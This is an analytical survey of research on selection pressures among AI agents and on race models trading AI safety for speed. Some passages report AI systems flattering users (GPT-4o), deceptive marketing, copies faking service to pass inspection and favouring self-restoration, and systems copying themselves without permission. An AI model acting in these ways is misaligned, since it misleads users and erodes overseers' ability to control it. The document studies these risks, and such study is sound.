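*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that met Lewontin's conditions by design. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

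Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers brought no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt.

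The agents had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market they were in. The model that rewrote the prompts also had no information about what the market paid for. Any adaptation therefore had to come from which prompts survived.

At the start, the agents got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens each, so the average agent lost just over 200 units a round in either market. At that rate it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The table gives the averages over ten runs of each market and of a control without selection.

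| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy and token use both rose, though neither change was statistically significant. Rewriting may have made the prompts more elaborate. If so, accuracy in the token market collapsed even though rewriting tended to raise it. Compared with the control, selection had a significant effect on final accuracy in both markets and on token use in the token market. Rewriting could explain the higher token use in the market with fines.

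Accuracy fell in the token market because language models calculate better when they write out their steps. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Prompts that discouraged writing out steps saved money, and agents lost no money for the wrong answers that resulted. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from one of the original 20.

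The experiment is good evidence that selection can ruin a trait the market doesn't price, but much weaker evidence about what real markets will do. A customer who got wrong answers nine times out of ten would normally go elsewhere, but nobody in the token market could. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do badly where buyers check the work, and see more danger where buyers can't or don't check it. They also tested only one model and one kind of problem, and neither market priced both accuracy and tokens.

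Buyers who do pay attention can also reward deception. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing.

### Competition for jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance labor market in which agents, unlike the arithmetic agents, could respond to their rivals. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve a skill. The platform favored low bids and good reputations. It paid the agreed fee whatever the quality of the work, but poor work hurt an agent's chances of being hired again.

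Eight language models from 2025 competed against each other and two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won the largest market share, 15%, by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5, which came second with 14.2%. Although gpt-oss-120b spent only 2.9% of rounds training, it had one of the best reputations, so the cheapest bidder was not doing the worst work.

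Different market rules rewarded different behavior. Agents undercut each other and trained less when the platform published winning prices, and they trained more when it tied pay to quality. Chiu and colleagues also prompted some agents to think about their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans. These agents won 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same model with standard prompts. Competition in this market therefore rewarded strategic ability as well as skill at the jobs. The simulation did not copy winning agents or remove losing ones, so it shows which behavior succeeded but not whether that behavior would have spread.

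An AI agent can also do many jobs at once, which lets the agents with the best reputations take much of the work. In tests with agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount and close to 1 if one gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job, because the variety gave more agents a niche.

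### Serving people or sustaining itself

If one agent wins most of the work, a flaw in it affects all of its copies. Lo and Zhao's November 2026 model starts from this weakness. Each copy of an AI system earns resources that it can use to make more copies. It can devote a fraction c of these resources to serving people, or use them all to multiply. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure hits all the copies at once with probability p. People then restore copies, giving priority to those that served them.

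Suppose the chance of failure in each cycle, p, is 5%, and the growth lost by serving people, c, is 10%. Suppose also that people always recognize which copies served them, and that the system cannot restore itself. If none of its copies serve people, the first failure wipes it out. If all of them do, every copy can recover, but the system grows 10% more slowly in normal cycles. It grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies serving people is p/c, or one half. Selection can therefore favor AI that helps people even if the AI doesn't understand the arrangement.

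This changes once the system can invest in restoring itself. Suppose people restore 95% of the copies that served them and 5% of those that did not. The best share of copies serving people is then about 45%, and each unit of resources spent on service yields 9 extra units of restoration by people. If each unit spent on the system's own backups yields more than 9 units of restoration, selection favors spending on backups and nothing on people. The share of copies serving people drops from 45% to zero at that threshold, although the system still spends about 4.5% of its resources on protection.

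If the ability to recover carries no penalty, the share of copies that serve people declines gradually instead. When failures occur in 2% of cycles and serving people carries a 10% penalty, at most a fifth of the copies serve people. Once the system can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, none of the copies serve people, however well people judge.

These changes could take centuries. In some simulations, Lo and Zhao first made AI serve people by penalizing copies that did not, then removed the penalties. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its new balance, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. The change would be faster if people restored all AI alike. If always serving people reduced a system's growth by 5% per cycle, its size relative to a selfish rival would fall to about 8% of the starting ratio in 50 cycles, or 25 years. Lo and Zhao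 present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the chance of a shared failure and the accuracy of human judgment are hard to estimate.

### Firms that serve people less

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a story in 2021 about what he called the "production web". Companies replace their workers with AI, then their managers and finally their chief executives, because the companies that do so outgrow the rest. They trade mostly with each other, faster than people can follow, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve human interests. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. None of the AI systems has to intend this. If one company held back, others would take over its business, so Critch thinks fixing individual systems would not be enough.

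Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a Darwinian version of the argument in 2023. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favor AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. He calls these traits selfish because of their effects, whatever the agent intends. He also doubts that the usual evolutionary causes of cooperation would protect people. Animals help relatives that share their genes, but AI systems would have more in common with each other than with humans. Animals also cooperate with partners that return favors, but people may have little to offer machines that are far more capable. In Lo and Zhao's model, people do have something to offer as long as AI needs them to restore it.

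*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on taxes needs a productive population, while one funded by oil revenue can more easily neglect its citizens. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could lose this reason to look after people, even if no AI system was selfish or deceptive and each did exactly what its owner wanted. Companies could also use their wealth to get laws that suited them, which would make people's loss of influence harder to reverse.

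In an automated economy, what competition selects for would depend largely on where firms' money came from. Suppose firms that mainly supply other AI-run firms make up 1% of the economy and grow 10% faster each year than firms that supply people. After 48 years, they would make up about half of the economy. But in an ordinary market, a firm that makes machine parts depends on someone further along the chain selling something that people want. For the advantage to last that long, AI-run firms would have to keep reinvesting their profits instead of paying them to human owners, who would spend much of the money on themselves. Owners might accept this for years if they expected larger profits later. Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit do not have evidence that this is happening.

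### People as breeders

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolution need not make AI selfish, because people decide which systems to copy. Dogs evolved too, but their breeders favored traits they liked. Boudry points out that companies, customers and regulators all want AI to be obedient and helpful. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Both kinds of scenario can meet Lewontin's conditions, so meeting those conditions does not by itself make AI dangerous.

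People could keep this control even if AI systems designed their own successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems design their descendants, but humans at first decide which systems get computing power.

People do not need to catch every agent with an unwanted trait to stop the trait from spreading. In the earlier example, where the trait gave a 10% growth advantage, finding and deleting one in 11 of the agents that had it each round would be enough. The difficulty is recognizing the trait. Customers will notice when an agent gives them the wrong refund, but they may never learn that it misled someone else to make a sale.

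Müller and his co-authors argue that breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to control, but selecting AI for intelligence could, because intelligence is what lets humans control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a poor comparison because they can only choose moves. AI agents that can use computers and spend money would be a better test.

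Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Lo and Zhao show how this can make strict control backfire. In one example, serving people reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, pretending to serve them reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge honest systems 10% of the time. Honest service spreads only if the penalty for failing inspection is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is smaller, systems that openly ignore people grow faster than honest ones, and if it is larger, mistaken penalties slow honest systems so much that those faking good behavior grow faster.

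Customers can also choose a trait that their supplier later regrets. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This supports Boudry, since people noticed the problem and the company fixed it. But the update had done well in tests with users, so their approval had helped to select the flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users objected, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers.

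Boudry accepts that some people will breed AI for addictive or aggressive traits. He compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He may be right about the cause, but this does little to answer Critch or Kulveit, whose arguments do not depend on evolution being blind. An owner who copies whichever agent earns the most is breeding agents, and an owner who chooses more carefully can lose out to competitors.

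The breeder reply is therefore strongest where customers can judge what they buy and the harm falls on them. It is weaker for harm to outsiders, because customers have little reason to punish it and regulators may be slow to notice it. It would be weaker still in an automated economy where AI systems chose the suppliers, because people could own every firm and still have little say in which agents spread.

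Both sides agree that AI systems would be much harder to control if they reproduced without human permission. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that Hendrycks's warning about superintelligent AI would apply in that case. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess how easily a deployed system could evolve and use measurable thresholds to decide when to restrict its copying.

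## Models of trading safety for speed

Selection can make AI systems less safe without anyone intending it, but the premise about safety spending concerns a deliberate choice, such as skipping a month of testing to stay ahead. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice in which each competitor sets its effort once and cannot respond to its rivals. Restraint can be easier to sustain when rivals react to each other over time, as in the repeated games described earlier.

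### Armstrong's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish.

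A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so its AI would work with a probability of just under s − d. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower's payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d ≥ e.

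Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower would get 0.2 either way and have no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With e = 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to keep the follower from overtaking, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

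The more skilled team still wins in both cases. It gives up safety only to stop the follower from overtaking, and both teams would be better off if the follower could promise not to try. In the first case, the leader could then be completely safe, which would raise its payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

A team with a bigger lead can take more precautions and still win, which makes the race safer. Big leads are more common when skill varies more between teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's skill at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice that bonus. If μ is close to 0, teams can get ahead only by taking risks, so none of them takes precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches to AI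 in which skipping precautions gives little advantage.

### Why information can raise the risk

Teams may know less than this about each other. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's skill, including its own; each team knows only its own skill; and every team knows every team's skill. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

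| | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, safety is highest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, this gives a safety level of 1, so neither team takes any risk.

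A team that knows only its own skill has a reason to take more risk if that skill is low. With two teams and e = 1, each team's best safety level is half its skill. The more skilled team always wins, so the race is very dangerous only if both teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's skill, the race is very dangerous whenever their skills are close, which happens more often. With μ = 2, the chance of disaster exceeds 80% in about 4% of races when teams know only their own skill and in 19% when they know both.

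The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when skill varies little and enmity is low, because nearly all teams that know only their own skill then turn out to be weak and take large risks. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster if each knows only its own skill and 67% if each knows both teams' skill.

Armstrong's race also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a state with a lead of k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 77% of the time if m is 6. Armstrong's race is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

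Once luck matters enough, the race is safer when rivals know each other's skill than when each knows only its own. Some rivals still learn that they are close, but they now gain little by cutting corners. Others learn that they are far apart and compete less. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the safer of these two cases changes when m is 6. However much luck matters, the race is at least as safe when rivals know nobody's skill, including their own, as when each knows only its own.

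It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in AI is. Since 2024, leads on capability indexes have lasted only weeks, and customers can switch to a newer model, so knowing who is ahead probably does little harm in ordinary product competition. A contest for a permanent lead would have a high m, and news that a rival was close behind could then be dangerous. But keeping progress secret would also make it harder to build the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

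Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Both sides may run dangerous tests along the way, as both superpowers did in the space race. Each side's precautions slow only itself, but its safety now depends partly on its rival's precautions, so both take fewer. Suppose that both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its skill. If the two sides were already taking some risk when only the winner's precautions mattered, each now chooses half as much safety.

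### More rivals

In the table, going from two teams to five makes every case more dangerous. When teams know nothing about their skill, the formula s = μ/(en) shows why. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, but a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount in both cases. When teams know only their own skill and μ is high, however, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with no need to cut safety. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

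Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about most fields of more than two developers. Each developer in his model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize, but the loosest restrictions any developer chooses determine the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. In one of his examples, the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster, and a technology 1% stronger than a rival's is about 35% more likely to win. The chance of disaster is zero with one developer, 42% with two, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

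In Armstrong's model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, whereas in Polborn's any careless developer can. Extra rivals therefore don't reduce the risk a developer creates by being careless in Polborn's model. They do make carelessness less useful, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Armstrong's assumption fits better if the first superhuman AI decides everything, and Polborn's fits better if any of several companies' systems could escape control.

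Those percentages are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which every developer drops all restrictions, because a developer that kept them would fall behind without making anybody safer. The most eager developer also sets the level of restrictions for all of them. Polborn mentions Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at first said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. Adding someone that cautious to Polborn's contest would not slow it, because once a rival had loosened its restrictions, the cautious player could loosen its own to the same level without adding to the risk.

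A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more firms do increase the risk, under a different assumption about resources. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a disaster.

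Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of engineers among more firms shifts engineers from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. As a made-up example, suppose two firms with 60 engineers each put 30 on speed and 30 on safety. If the same 120 engineers were split evenly among four firms, the closer competition might lead each firm to put 20 on speed and 10 on safety. The number working on speed would rise from 60 to 80, and the number working on safety would fall from 60 to 40.

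They also find a critical market size, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it and above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Firms in the larger market race because dropping out doesn't protect them from a disaster caused by a rival's AGI. As Dziuda put it in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Say that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 30, and otherwise earns its developer 10. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6. If a rival will build it anyway, a firm that drops out can expect −12, while a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning can expect −9.

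In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses similar reasoning to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their spending on AI, although standard theory favors waiting when a project is very uncertain and a mistake would be expensive.

The critical size also affects what governments should do about chips and money. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical size it also makes a disaster less likely when AGI arrives, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above that size, more resources make a disaster more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in one with two or three firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda favors both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by leading private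 firms to compete more carefully.

These models do not settle whether the AI industry would be safer with two leading developers or ten. Chip shortages make it reasonable to assume for a year or two that developers split a fixed pool of money and chips, but the assumption fails when a new company brings its own investors and chips. In all of these models, a developer takes more care when it has no rival than when it has one.

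### The prize and the shared risk

A company may cut corners on safety because it wants to win, or because most of the harm would fall on others. The two reasons call for different remedies, so it would help to know which matters more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two.

Gan models three laboratories during what he calls a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A disaster at any laboratory wipes out all three. If there is no disaster, each keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Reaching the end of the takeoff period a year earlier multiplies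 a laboratory's odds of winning the prize by about 2.5.

In Gan's model, going slower gives safety research more time before dangerous capabilities arrive, and an extra year of research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds. But a slower laboratory also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. He measures this reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over the whole period, which for small risks is close to the probability of disaster.

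A laboratory delays only if the value of a month outweighs what it loses by waiting. If all three laboratories followed a common rule, they would lose only the interest on their future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. But each laboratory's research creates only a third of the danger, so if one slows down alone, it removes only a third as much, and the value of a month would have to be three times as high, or 0.75%, to justify the delay. That laboratory also gives up some of its chance at the prize, which raises the required value by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure for the common rule.

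The table shows what happens if one or both of these forces disappear.

| | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Each counts all the danger it adds, but the prize still rewards speed** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **The prize no longer rewards speed, but each counts a third of the danger** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
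| **All follow a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. The share of that reduction that comes from ending the contest for the prize depends on the order of the changes. If the contest ended first, the chance would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If the laboratories first began to count all the danger they add, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would account for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

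The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including its chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Either force alone leads to fairly slow research, but together they produce a race at 50%.

The first row of the table is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to spend 50% on capability. He describes his inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. The other rows follow from the first row and further assumptions, such as computing power doubling every six months. Because of this growth, an almost complete halt to research only quadruples the takeoff period.

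Some of his conclusions change with these assumptions. If the chance of disaster in the race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when it ends first and 20% when it ends second. The average is 44%, so the risk that laboratories impose on one another is the bigger factor. If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, impatience and the shared risk would be enough to make the laboratories spend more than 50% on capability even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%, though those surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed.

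Delay also helps only because safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, slowing down would prolong the danger, and the laboratories would go at full speed even under the common rule. If researchers can learn to control an advanced AI only by working with one, delay would therefore help much less than Gan expects.

The common rule may not be best for society either, because Gan chooses it to maximize the laboratories' profits. This leaves out the losses to customers from waiting four more years for better AI and to everyone else from a disaster. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months, with a 47% chance of disaster.

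In Gan's model, adding laboratories speeds up the race. With two, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the chance of disaster is 53%. With four or five, research takes up all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the chance of disaster is 81%. These cases assume that each laboratory's share of the danger shrinks as others enter, so each sees less risk in moving fast. If each new laboratory instead brings as much danger as the existing ones, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but in his calculations the total risk still rises with the number of laboratories, up to five.

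### Restraint by one laboratory

If one of Gan's three laboratories adopts the slow pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is substantial, but it is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A smaller cut by one laboratory achieves a similar proportion of what the same cut by all three would. If one laboratory reduces capability research to 10% of its computing, the chance of disaster falls to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction from all three doing so.

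In Gan's model with three laboratories, if one slows slightly, the others slow too when the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business each would keep. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect competitors to slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution, which can leave every firm better off.

The contrast shows that a laboratory can reduce the risk in these models by stopping alone, which partly answers the complaint that doing so is useless. But that laboratory gives up most of its chance at the prize, and it would gain by going back to racing. Gan makes the same point about voluntary promises in general, including the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed anyway.

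### Publishing everything

Gan finds that if the three laboratories each published all their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without an agreement. No laboratory could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each discovery would also advance all three systems, so each laboratory would weigh the whole increase in danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. The result resembles the patent race in which a loser can copy the discovery immediately.

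Sharing methods can make a race safer, which is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information can make a race more dangerous, because the danger comes from information about progress. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a new reason to hurry, whereas sharing methods lets the team that is behind catch up. A rule that made companies report their progress but let them keep their methods secret would share the dangerous kind of information without the helpful kind.

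Gan's result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. If a company releases its methods six months late or holds back its best work, it keeps a lead, and part of the contest returns. Published methods would also reach foreign developers outside the arrangement and people who want to misuse them, and the model includes neither. Companies that already withhold research to protect their lead have little reason to be the first to publish.

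### Does safety really cost speed?

The premise about safety spending depends on safety slowing a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which extends Armstrong's model, explicitly assumes that meeting higher safety standards is costly and so reduces speed. This is plainly true of some precautions, such as waiting a month to launch a model so that outside experts can test it, but other safety work makes the product better.

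The best-known example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people intended. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress are complements, so investing in either makes investing in the other more worthwhile.

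If each unit of safety in Armstrong's race reduced speed by only half as much, the follower would have to give up 0.4 of safety instead of 0.2 to make up the leader's advantage of 0.2. The leader's limit would double from d/e to 2d/e, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20% when e is 0.5, or from 80% to 60% when e is 1. If safety did not reduce speed at all, the follower could not overtake by being reckless, and both teams would be completely safe.

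Some safety work is profitable, and a company has reason to do it even without a rival or a regulator. Competition threatens the unprofitable work, such as delaying a launch or limiting what an AI agent may do without approval. Progress in safety can also speed up the race. Human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which set off much of the present rivalry. In one variation of Gan's model, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of their computing spent on capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

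A reputation for safety could make up for lost speed if it won customers. If customers reward half of each unit of safety, a team's score falls by only half a unit for each unit it adds, as if safety slowed the team half as much. This works only if customers can tell how safe a product is. That is much easier for a chatbot that gives bad advice every week than for a system with a small chance of causing one enormous disaster, because the company behind such a system can have an excellent record until it fails.

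Liability more directly makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In Gan's model, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 33% when each laboratory counts all the danger it adds, which is roughly what perfect liability between the laboratories could achieve. Competition for the prize keeps the chance far above the 6% under the common rule. Liability to everyone else who would suffer could lower it further.

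In practice, a company's liability is limited by what it owns. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and a $300 million test would make it one percentage point less likely. The test prevents $1 billion of expected damage. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the test is worth only $100 million to its owners and they skip it. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of insurance, the test would save its insurer $500 million in expected claims, and a well-informed insurer would lower the premium by enough to make the test worth running. Insurance could not cover a disaster that also destroyed the insurer.

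## Evidence that competitors cut corners

Equilibrium models show when a competitor would gain by cutting corners, but people and companies do not always do what would benefit them. The researchers The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and their colleagues have spent several years studying a race game simple enough to test with human players. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster, but it risks a setback that makes the developer lose its winnings.

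In evolutionary models such as the one in *To regulate or not*, developers tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate the best strategy, so profitable behavior spreads. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 each. In the same time, two unsafe developers would average 75 each, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one would average 150 and leave the other with nothing. If unsafe work has a 50% chance of a setback, the average falls to 37.5 for each of two unsafe developers and to 75 for an unsafe developer facing a safe one.

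In a population split evenly between the two types, safe developers then average 25 and unsafe ones about 56. Others copy the unsafe developers until everyone earns 37.5 instead of 50. With these numbers, the trap exists when the risk of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, everyone is better off being unsafe, and above it, safe development spreads.

### The race game with people

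In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play a version of this game online, each in the role of a company. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so races averaged nine rounds. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

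Unsafe moves also raised a player's own risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who was unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20% risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed the choices of 338. Their main prediction, registered in advance, was that players would be safer with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but both groups chose unsafe moves 56% of the time. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

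The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe moves 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that players responded to risk, because the difference between groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for gambling. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The size of the prize may explain why the risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players are always safe, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of losing those points, so the player still averages about 99. The other player then has the same reason to make an unsafe move. If they keep responding to each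 other this way until every move is unsafe, they average 6.8 points each.

The players may not have reasoned this way, since random choices would have been unsafe half the time, which is not far from 56%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest one, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who trailed also chose unsafe moves more often, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, the effect of trailing was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, those further ahead tended to choose unsafe moves more often, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

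In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, which leaves out the externality in the third premise. Players in every group also faced a rival, so the results can't show how much competition itself contributed. Measuring this would require a comparison group that played alone, or for a prize that did not depend on who was ahead.

### The same game with language models

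In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5 nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini Flash models ranged from 73% to 83%.

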